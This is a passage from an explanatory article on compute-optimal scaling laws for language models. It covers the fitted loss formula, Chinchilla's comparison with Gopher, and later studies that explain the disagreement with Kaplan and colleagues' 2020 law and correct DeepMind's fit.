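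Theory gives some guidance on the exponents. For simple two-layer networks, the size term should shrink in proportion to N^(−1/2), and general results on training algorithms suggest D^(−1/2) for the text term. Hoffmann and colleagues left both exponents free, and both came out lower:

E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28.

With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts the text term by 18 percent. E is close to 1.7 nats, the loss at which Kaplan and colleagues' laws crossed and which they had suggested as a possible limit for language. The match may be a coincidence, though, because the two studies used different text and vocabularies.

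The best split follows in the same way as it did from the 2020 learning curve. Substituting D = C / (6N) gives

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N then gives

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.

Together with C = 6ND, this leads to

N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β))

D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α / (α + β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)).

The exponents of C add up to 1, and they depend only on how fast the two terms fall. If α and β were equal, parameters and tokens would each grow as the square root of compute. The text term falls slightly more slowly than the size term, so tokens have to grow slightly faster than parameters. The paper's exponents are 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

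In Kaplan and colleagues' learning curve, the training term fell so steeply that a few more steps kept it small. In DeepMind's fit, the exponents for model size and text are similar, so reducing either term takes a lot of compute, and the best split of compute between them makes the size term slightly smaller than the text term.

The results are sensitive to rounding. With the coefficients as printed, the best model for Gopher's budget has 32 billion parameters, but the paper reports 40 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise values in comments in the original paper's source file, including α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. These values give 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The table also uses them for Gopher and Chinchilla.

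| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Optimum by the formula | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |

By this formula, Gopher's lack of text added four times as much to its predicted loss as its limited size did. Changing to Chinchilla's split between size and text lowers the predicted loss by about 0.05 nats, and moving to the formula's optimum lowers it by only another 0.003. Loss changes so little near the optimum that models of 40 billion and 70 billion parameters are almost equally good, but Gopher is far enough away that its predicted loss is clearly higher.

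### How far the estimates agree

To estimate the uncertainty, Hoffmann and colleagues refitted each model 100 times to random samples of 80 percent of the data. The ranges in the table leave out the lowest and highest tenth of the results.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) | 0.50 (0.501 to 0.512) |
| Fixed compute | 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) | 0.51 (0.483 to 0.529) |
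| Fitted formula | 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) | 0.54 (0.542 to 0.543) |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The ranges for the fitted formula are far too narrow, and the one for parameters doesn't contain the rounded estimate of 0.46. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. The ranges were too narrow because the fitting algorithm stopped too early, as one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed.

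The three estimates are not fully independent, because the formula uses the final losses from the runs behind the other two methods. A problem with those runs could therefore affect all three. Their agreement does show that the result doesn't depend on one way of analyzing the data.

For large budgets, the formula gives smaller models than the other methods do. Hoffmann and colleagues traced this to a slight curve in the data. On a logarithmic plot, the best model size should rise in a straight line as compute increases, but in their runs the line bent downwards. The fitting procedure gave little weight to the smallest runs, which matched the formula poorly, so the fit followed the flatter part of the curve. The team also fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points from the training curves, and each line gave a different projection. If the bend continues,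 the best models for large budgets are smaller than a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would imply, and need even more text. The team mentioned this possibility but didn't correct for it.

The practical result was a list of how much text a model of each size should be trained on. The compute figures here come from the training-curve method.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Tokens (training curves) | Tokens (fixed compute) | Tokens (formula) |
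|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 1.92 × 10¹⁹ | 8.0 billion | 7.7 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.23 × 10²² | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
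| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ | 11.0 trillion | 13.4 trillion | 43.5 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

Only the training-curve column appears in the paper's main text, and the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from it. The ratio in that column is between 20 and 22 at every size. The paper describes the other two methods' estimates as similar. The fixed-compute estimates are similar, but for a model with 175 billion parameters the formula gives more than three times as many tokens as the training-curve method.

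The paper's running text instead gives 4.2 trillion tokens for that size and 6.8 trillion for 280 billion parameters. These numbers are close to those from the fixed-compute method, but Hoffmann and colleagues don't give a source for them. Later in 2022, they received an Outstanding Paper award for the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the conference version, they dropped the sentence containing the 4.2 trillion figure. They also changed LaMDA's disputed total from 168 billion training tokens to 768 billion, so the lower figure was probably a misprint.

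### A small test against the 2020 law

Before training the large model, Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules at 10²¹ FLOPs. They calculated that the 2020 law gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters for this budget. (The constants in Kaplan and colleagues' appendix give the same figure if half the compute counts as C_min.) The training-curve method gave 2.86 billion. The team trained models of 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters. The budget allowed about 35 billion tokens for the larger model and 60 billion for the smaller.

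The smaller model finished with the lower loss. Both models had the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width, so little apart from the split between model size and training text could explain the difference. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, but at this scale the model size recommended in 2020 is only 1.6 times DeepMind's. The gap widens as compute grows.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

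DeepMind gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters, the top of the range it had estimated with the three methods, citing dataset and computational efficiency. A model at the bottom of the range would have needed slightly more text than DeepMind had prepared.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but each layer is half as wide, which makes the model a quarter of the size. Its training text came from the same corpus as Gopher's, in slightly different proportions. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens covered DeepMind's main collection of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, but used only part of each of the other sources. About nine tenths of the tokens were distinct text.

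The paper describes Chinchilla and Gopher as having used the same compute. The rule C = 6ND gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, a difference of 17 percent, although DeepMind's more detailed counts for Gopher are higher. Even if the whole difference were real, the fitted formula suggests it would lower the loss by only about 0.005 nats.

| Test | What it measures | Chinchilla | Gopher |
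|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h | High-school reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| TriviaQA, five examples | Factual recall | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| Natural Questions, five examples | Factual recall | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 74.9% | 70.1% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 80.8% | 79.2% |
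| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) | 7.16 | 7.75 |

MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing gives 25 percent. GPT-3 had scored 43.9 percent, and human experts are estimated to score 89.8 percent. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that figure more than a year early.

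Chinchilla gained about 10 points on reading comprehension and TriviaQA, but very little on HellaSwag and nothing on PIQA, where the much larger MT-NLG was still slightly ahead with 82.0 percent. Training on more text exposes a model to more facts, so one would expect large gains in factual recall.

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and tied in machine learning and medical genetics. It did worse in college mathematics (32.0 percent against Gopher's 37.0), econometrics (38.6 against 43.0), moral scenarios (36.5 against 40.2) and formal logic (33.3 against 35.7). Both models did poorly in all four subjects, so these losses may not mean much.

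Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher on four BIG-bench tasks. The two largest gaps were in detecting dark humour (66.2 percent against Gopher's 83.1) and in "crash blossoms", headlines that are easy to misread (47.6 against 63.6). The other two were in mathematical induction (47.3 against 57.6) and a test of logical arguments (56.2 against 59.1). Several of the tasks on which Chinchilla scored lower involve mathematics or logic, but the pattern is not consistent, because it scored higher than Gopher on high-school mathematics and abstract algebra.

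### Whether the models had seen the answers

Perplexity is another way to express loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely continuations. Hoffmann and colleagues may have copied the wrong score for Gopher in their WikiText-103 comparison. They gave its perplexity as 7.75, but Rae and colleagues had reported 8.12 on that test, next to a score of 7.75 on Curation Corpus, a set of news summaries. If 7.75 was a copying error, Chinchilla's lead was larger than reported.

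They also advised caution about tests of this kind. With its extra text, Chinchilla was more likely than Gopher to have come across the test passages during training. For that reason they put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and question answering. (The main text of the conference version omits this warning from its results.)

DeepMind's own precautions don't fit that advice very well. Before training Gopher, Rae and colleagues removed documents from the corpus if they closely resembled the test passages of WikiText-103 and some other older tests. They did not do this for tests that appeared after they built the corpus in November 2020, including MMLU, BIG-bench and the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources. WikiText-103 therefore had some protection from leakage that MMLU lacked. The BIG-bench result is more reassuring because many of its tasks are new and their creators took steps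 to keep them off the web.

On the Pile, Chinchilla improved on Gopher in every category. The largest improvement, 16 percent, was on old books from Project Gutenberg. Chinchilla processed about five times as much text from books as Gopher did, and old books circulate in many copies, so part of that improvement could come from memorization.

### How much of the gain came from the text

Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than its size and the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, from Adam to a variant called AdamW. The team also stopped the program that divides text into tokens from standardising unusual characters. About 94 percent of the vocabulary stayed the same, and the change helped the model represent mathematics and chemistry.

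The most important of these changes may have been storing the parameters more precisely. Gopher's training stored each parameter with few digits. Rae and colleagues later found that many adjustments were too small to register, so many parameters stayed the same over many steps. Chinchilla's training fixed this by keeping a more precise copy of each parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla's optimiser and extra precision clearly beat Gopher's settings on a 680-million-parameter model trained on the same text. They didn't repeat this test at full scale, so nobody knows how well Gopher would have done with the new settings.

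On the Pile's web pages, Chinchilla needed 0.024 fewer bits than Gopher to encode each byte of text, an improvement of 0.06 to 0.07 nats per token at about four bytes per token. The fitted formula predicted an improvement of about 0.05 from the change in model size and amount of training text, and a later refit by Besiroglu and colleagues predicts about 0.03. Splitting compute better between size and text could therefore account for roughly two fifths to three quarters of the improvement on this kind of text. The rest would reflect the technical changes, leakage or errors in the formula.

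This weakens the Gopher comparison as a measure of the benefit of more text, but it weakens the case for a different split of compute less. That case rests mainly on the smaller runs, where the loss valleys show that a model can be too large for its compute budget. At large scale, DeepMind had only two comparable runs, with none in between, and it trained Chinchilla only once. The smaller runs also stayed within a single epoch, so they don't show how to divide compute when a laboratory has too little text and must repeat it.

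In April 2022 Google released PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and, by DeepMind's count, 768 billion training tokens. It did better than Chinchilla on a range of tasks. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, pointed out that PaLM had used about five times as much compute, and that their methods predicted it would do better despite a poor split of that compute between parameters and training text. The fitted formula gives a predicted loss of 1.905 for PaLM and 1.921 for Chinchilla. For PaLM's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, about four times as much text as Google had used.

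## Why did the two studies disagree, and has Chinchilla's result held up?

Both studies trained Transformers on mostly English text, yet Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows as C^0.50. In 2024, two groups traced most of the gap to the smallest models in the 2020 study. Kaplan and colleagues had undercounted the compute those models used and trained them with settings better suited to larger ones. These errors steepened the trend that OpenAI then extrapolated to GPT-3. Researchers have also found faults in the Chinchilla paper, but correcting the most serious one brings the estimates from its three methods closer together.

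### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had planned theirs for 131 billion tokens, even where they measured the loss much earlier. Partway through such a run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had lowered the rate by that point. This made short training look worse than it was.

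This can favour large models if the penalty on short training is heaviest at small budgets, where runs are shortest. With a fixed budget, a smaller model can train on more text, so the penalty should make small models look better. It therefore inflates the best amount of text at small budgets but leaves it about right at larger ones. The exponent depends on how the best amount changes across budgets, so text appears to grow slowly with compute, and model size quickly.

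Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the final loss, but not that it changes the best split. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested whether it does in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using over 900 training runs and models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. At their compute budgets, which were similar to those of 2020, the best run never used more than 10 billion tokens. By that point, a schedule planned for 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent, so almost every run that mattered had the same high rate. After correcting two other faults, the team gave each run a schedule of its own length, which lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

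They later reproduced Chinchilla's exponent of 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Lowering the rate during training reduced the loss, including at larger budgets, so laboratories have good reason to do it, but it had little effect on which model size was best.

A much smaller experiment points to the same conclusion. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trained five models of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters under several schedules. The exponent rose from 0.46 with a schedule like Kaplan and colleagues' to 0.49 with one like DeepMind's, whereas it should have fallen if the schedule explained the disagreement.

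Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed to the small size of many of the 2020 models. That observation has held up better, because the faults that later studies identified are most serious in small models.

### The compute of the last layer

A language model first looks up each token in its embedding table, which takes almost no computation. The last layer then gives every entry in the vocabulary a score, which takes a multiplication and an addition for every number in a table of the same size. Many models use a single table for both jobs. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of their parameter counts and the last layer out of their compute counts. Porian and colleagues suggest that Kaplan's team did so because its models shared the table.

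The last layer accounts for most of a very small model's compute. The smallest model in Porian and colleagues' set has 5.2 million parameters with the last layer and 0.33 million without it, so the 2020 method would leave out 94 percent of its compute. For their largest model, the method would leave out 8 percent.

Leaving out the last layer undercounts small models by a larger fraction than large ones, which makes the exponent too high. In the same set, the full parameter count grows elevenfold, from 5.2 million to 57 million, but the count without the last layer grows a hundredfold, from 0.33 million to 33 million. If the true exponent is 0.5, the larger model is the best one for about 123 times as much compute as the smaller. The faulty count also inflates that growth in compute ninefold, to about 1,100 times. A hundredfold increase in parameters for 1,100 times the compute gives an exponent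 of 0.66.

Pearce and Song showed that this kind of error could produce Kaplan and colleagues' result almost by itself. If a network's depth and width grow together, its embedding table grows in proportion to the width and the rest of the network in proportion to the cube of the width. The total number of parameters is then

N_total = N + 47,500 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. They estimated the constant from DeepMind's list of models. By this formula, the embeddings make up half of a model when N is about 10 million, and a negligible part of a very large one.

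Pearce and Song put this relationship into Chinchilla's loss formula and generated training curves for 20 simulated models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. They then measured size and compute as Kaplan and colleagues had. The best model size grew as C^0.74 with DeepMind's published coefficients and as C^0.78 with a corrected set. Training runs that followed Chinchilla's law exactly could therefore have produced an exponent close to 0.73. Results from five real models agreed with the simulation, with an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were left out.

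The same adjustment accounts for much of another disagreement. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' fits, the lowest loss at each compute budget C falls as C^−0.057. In Chinchilla's formula, the part of the loss above the floor E falls about three times as fast, with an exponent between −0.155 and −0.178. When Pearce and Song fitted a power law with no floor to their simulated small models, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, they got exponents of −0.066 to −0.069, much closer to the 2020 value.

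The simulation shows that miscounting was enough to produce the 2020 exponent, but does not rule out other causes. It assumes that every small model was trained as well as possible, and Kaplan and colleagues' small models were not.

### Warm-up and batch size

Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up, the early stretch in which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model with 10 million parameters should train on only 200 million tokens, so it would finish about an eighth of the way through the warm-up. To perform well, such a model had to train for longer than would otherwise have been best, which inflated the best amount of text at small budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed this pattern to the later part of the learning-rate schedule. When Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters,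 the exponent fell from 0.70 to 0.60.

The batches were also too large for small models. With 524,000 tokens per batch, a model trained on 200 million tokens updates its parameters only about 380 times. Porian and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each model size, using batches of about 41,000 tokens for their smallest model and 1.3 million for their largest. For the smaller models, they had to make the optimiser average over more past steps, because small batches give noisier updates.

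They ran the whole series on two collections of web text. OpenWebText2 resembles the text OpenAI used in 2020, and RefinedWeb resembles the web pages that made up about half of DeepMind's text.

| Training setup | Exponent for parameters, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for parameters, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
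| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last column gives the range of the best ratio across all the compute budgets. With the 2020 setup, the best ratio at one budget was almost 200 times the best ratio at another. After the corrections, it hardly varied between budgets.

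Counting the last layer accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the total fall in the exponent, correcting the warm-up for about 30 percent, and tuning for 25 to 30 percent. These shares leave out the step that matched the decay, because the final setup had no decay, and they depend somewhat on the order in which the team made the corrections.

The starting point of 0.84 to 0.86 corresponds to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found before correcting for batch size. Porian and colleagues also got 0.72, close to the corrected 0.73, when they kept their tuned settings but brought back the long warm-up and again left the last layer out of the count. The last layer and the warm-up are therefore enough to explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.50.

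Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of that gap to counting, while Porian and colleagues attribute a substantial share to the warm-up. Porian and colleagues' account has better support because it comes from real runs at roughly the scale of the 2020 study, whereas Pearce and Song's experiment used about a thousandth of that compute. Both groups agree that counting was the largest single cause.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, suggested in early 2024 that different training text might explain part of the disagreement. The table gives little support to this, since the two text collections end up with nearly the same exponent. The corrections also weaken the support for the 2020 law from Henighan and colleagues' work on images and video. According to Porian and colleagues, that work used the same way of counting and a similarly long warm-up, so its agreement with the language result may have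 come from shared errors.

Porian and colleagues chose their tuning settings by training each model on 20 tokens per parameter, which may have favoured that ratio. They checked for this and judged the effect to be small. Their final fit for RefinedWeb, extrapolated to the compute used for Chinchilla, gives a model within 15 percent of Chinchilla's size. That compute is more than 10,000 times their largest budget in the series.

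Neither the missing layer nor the warm-up would matter much for a model the size of GPT-3, because the last layer is a tiny part of such a model and the warm-up's 1.57 billion tokens are about half a percent of its training. The error came from fitting a line to small models and extending it to large ones.

### Correcting Chinchilla's loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method, the fitted loss formula, called for about three times as much text as either of the other two for a model of GPT-3's size. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, found that a fitting error caused most of the difference.

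DeepMind hadn't released the data, so "Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" recovered 245 training runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. Each run was a coloured dot. Its position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. The replication then fitted Chinchilla's loss formula to 240 of these runs.

| Coefficient | DeepMind's fit | Corrected fit | Standard error |
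|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The fitting program searches for the coefficients that give the smallest total error. DeepMind's team had averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up. With over 400 runs, this made every improvement hundreds of times smaller than it should have been, so the program stopped before reaching the best fit. In the refits behind the published ranges, the coefficients hardly moved from their starting values, which made the ranges far too narrow.

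Rounding made the printed formula less accurate. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the text term by about 13 percent for a training run on 100 billion tokens. Using the unrounded values removes much of the mismatch between the formula and the data, but Besiroglu and colleagues still found that their own fit was clearly better.

The corrected formula gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget, almost exactly what DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. For a model with 175 billion parameters, it gives about 3.1 trillion tokens instead of 12 trillion. The highest of DeepMind's three estimates of the missing text was therefore wrong, and the estimates near 4 trillion are more reliable.

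Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other runs with similar compute. The researchers didn't know why these losses were so high. Including the five runs raises the best ratio to about 26 tokens per parameter, but the formula fits them badly. MT-NLG had a similarly low ratio, 0.5 tokens per parameter, so the formula may predict its loss poorly too.

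Their fit also leaves more uncertainty than the original paper suggested. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, it is consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, and even 4 is more than twice GPT-3's ratio.

### Errors in the parameter counts

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter under all three readings of DeepMind's ambiguous model sizes. They then deliberately altered the parameter counts, refitting the formula each time, to see how wrong the sizes would have to be to change this result.

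Multiplying every count by the same number changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows, so parameters and tokens should still grow together. Random errors mainly make the estimates less certain and push the ratio up somewhat.

Adding the same number of parameters to every model distorts the result more, because it changes small models by a larger percentage than big ones, so the best ratio starts to rise or fall with compute. Adding or subtracting about 4 million to 40 million parameters, when the smallest model had only 42 million, moved α between 0.20 and 0.48. Errors that exaggerate or shrink the differences between small and large models also change the trend. The 2020 study's omission of the embeddings was an error of this general kind.

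Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla. Their tests support this for the parameter counts, because the real ambiguity in those counts is much smaller than the errors that changed the result. But they used the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered from the figure, and they didn't test for errors in the losses or for the effects of a poor training setup.

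### Disagreements between fitting methods

The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) compared over 50 papers on scaling laws. It found that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting method can significantly change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. In 2026, several groups measured how large these effects can be.

Czech and colleagues examined DeepMind's second method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. Many laboratories have adopted this method, including Meta, which used it for its 2024 Llama 3 models. Czech and colleagues read Meta's results off a published graph and extended them to the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The parabolas gave a token count about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did. If the direct fit is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5 percent of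 the compute, worth about $1.4 million.

At a fixed compute budget, a model trained on 60 percent too many tokens has too few parameters, so its ratio of tokens to parameters is about 2.6 times too high. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and dividing its compute by six times that number gives 15.6 trillion training tokens, or 39 per parameter. If Meta chose those dimensions from its parabolas, the best ratio according to the direct fit would be nearer 15.

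Czech and colleagues repeated the comparison with the recovered Chinchilla runs. At Chinchilla's budget, the parabolas appeared to waste 37.9 percent of the compute, or 12.5 percent after checks for badly placed samples and other problems. These percentages are hard to reconcile with DeepMind's published analysis, whose parabolas gave 63 billion parameters. That is close enough to the corrected formula's 72 billion that the difference would waste almost no compute. Reading the data from a figure may have added to the error.

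Fitting the formula directly has its own problem, because very different coefficients can match the data about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ran the standard procedure on four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. They then looked for other coefficients that fitted at least as well and compared the predictions far beyond the largest run. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

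Some of this came from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the smallest possible. But in a simulated example, two fits that were both within 1 percent of the best possible still gave predictions that differed by a factor of 75 at 300 times the largest training budget. DeepMind extrapolated similarly far when it projected to Gopher's budget, which was 192 times the largest budget in its second method.

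Mlodozeniec and Frei compared predictions for models with 20 tokens per parameter, so their result concerns the predicted loss at that ratio. They didn't measure how much the best ratio itself varies. This makes the formula less reliable than its smooth curves suggest for estimating how much a model would have gained from more text.

The formula may also have the wrong shape. It adds a size term to a text term, which implies that an extra billion tokens helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta with two large grids of training runs and found that it wasn't true. Increasing size and text together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would predict. They proposed adding one exponent, k:

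L(N, D) = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. In the main fits, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and errors outside the range of the fitted data were usually much smaller than with Chinchilla's formula. Chinchilla's formula was accurate in the middle of each grid but less accurate at the edges, where models had very little or a great deal of text for their size.

This problem is less serious for the 2022 result than for later uses of the formula. On the original Chinchilla measurements and a set of runs on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the new formula was about as accurate as the old one.

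### Studies that sample too few ratios

Many later studies trained all their models at 20 tokens per parameter, or at a few fixed ratios. This can work for predicting the loss of a larger model trained the same way, but it says little about whether the ratio is right. If D = kN in every run (here k is the number of tokens per parameter), the loss formula becomes

L = A / N^α + (B / k^β) / N^β + E.

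Both terms now depend only on N. If α and β are nearly equal, as they are in the corrected Chinchilla fit, the terms fall at almost the same rate, and the data can't show how much of the loss comes from each. Without that split, the fit can't determine how to divide compute between model size and training text.

In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), Kricheli, Reid and colleagues worked out how widely the ratios need to vary for A and B to be reasonably easy to separate. They checked 24 published studies against this requirement, and 13 failed, three because they used a single ratio. Most of the other ten failed by a small margin. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.036 to 341.

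They also trained about 1,900 small models of 5 million to 77 million parameters. Fits to a broad grid of sizes and text amounts predicted new runs better than fits to a narrow set of ratios in 97.3 percent of comparisons. In one case, using Wikipedia text, the best model size grew as C^0.36 in the narrow fit and as C^0.68 in the broad one. Neither exponent is reliable, because the broad fit put the lowest possible loss at zero, which is implausible. Still, the choice of runs alone changed the exponent by 0.32, more than the 0.23 difference between Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's.

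The advantage of broad sampling is less certain for larger models. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal numbers of runs from five public collections, the broader selections did better in only 47 percent of comparisons. But researchers still can't find the best ratio by testing only one, whatever the size of their models.

### Why the best ratio varies

Twenty tokens per parameter is a convenient summary of one set of experiments. For the ratio to stay fixed as budgets grow, the exponents α and β must be equal, because under Chinchilla's formula

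D / N ∝ C^((α − β) / (α + β)).

The optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters rises by about 22 percent for every tenfold increase in compute with DeepMind's original coefficients, but falls by about 6 percent with the corrected ones. The corrected exponents, α and β, differ by only 0.018, and each has a standard error of about 0.02, so we can't tell from the data whether the ratio rises or falls.

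Other datasets show clearer trends, but in opposite directions. In Videau and colleagues' fits to the Farseer collection, 404 published runs of models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, the best ratio falls as compute grows, while in their fits to Meta's own 134 runs it rises. At ten times the largest compute budget in the Farseer data, their formula and Chinchilla's give ratios that differ by a factor of about ten. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction of the trend depends on the data and the architecture.

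| Study | Runs | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Chinchilla, recovered from a figure | About 20, and 4 to 40 at 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| Porian and colleagues, 2024 | RefinedWeb | 14 to 16 |
| Porian and colleagues, 2024 | OpenWebText2 | 11 to 22 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025 | Chinchilla, with three sets of model sizes | About 20 |
| Videau and colleagues, 2026 | Farseer | Falls as compute grows |
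| Videau and colleagues, 2026 | Meta's own runs | Rises as compute grows |

The estimates near 20 are less independent than the table might suggest, because two of them use the same recovered data.

Data quality is one possible reason for the variation. DeepSeek concluded in 2024 that better text favours larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. On OpenWebText2, which it judged to be of higher quality, its exponent for parameters was 0.578. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek had to repeat text, since the collection holds only about 30 billion tokens. The effect of quality is plausible, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

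Porian and colleagues' corrections show that the training recipe matters. With the same text and models, a long warm-up and untuned settings changed the best ratio several-fold. Model improvements may matter too. MiniCPM's developers found that their family of small models, released in 2024, needed more text per parameter than Chinchilla, and they credited better model designs. But Porian and colleagues used most of the same advances and still got a result close to Chinchilla's. MiniCPM's developers also sampled only six ratios, from 10 to 60, and their experimental design is one of those that failed Kricheli and colleagues' test.

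Even near-equal growth of parameters and training text may not hold for very different networks or data. One study of simple networks without attention found that the best size grows as only C^0.35, so their training text would need to grow much faster than a Transformer's. In contrast, the published exponents for two multimodal models that Czech and colleagues examined imply that parameters should grow faster than text. Parameters would grow as C^0.61 for a model of mixed audio and text, and as C^0.66 for a model that uses only part of its network for each token. The second figure is not far from Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, although it comes from a different kind of model and data.

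Some of the variation comes from how researchers count tokens. Jurassic-1's large vocabulary encodes the same text in 28 percent fewer tokens than GPT-3's, so 20 tokens per parameter with GPT-3's vocabulary would be about 14 with Jurassic-1's. How researchers count compute also matters. When Porian and colleagues included the cost of attention, their predicted optimum at Chinchilla's budget rose by about 16 billion parameters, which lowers the ratio of tokens to parameters by roughly a third.

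However, a laboratory doesn't need to know the ratio precisely. At Gopher's budget, the corrected formula gives a best ratio of about 18 tokens per parameter. Training at 5 or 74 would raise the predicted loss by only 0.005 nats, equivalent to wasting about a sixth of the compute. At Gopher's ratio of 1.1, the predicted increase is about five times as large.

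## How much usable text was left out of training?

GPT-3's training compute would have suited a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens of text, while a model of GPT-3's size would have needed 3 to 4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had already prepared more text than its compute budget required. OpenAI had prepared only about half of the 1 trillion tokens, but the public web archive it was drawing on held several times more.

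### What DeepMind had ready

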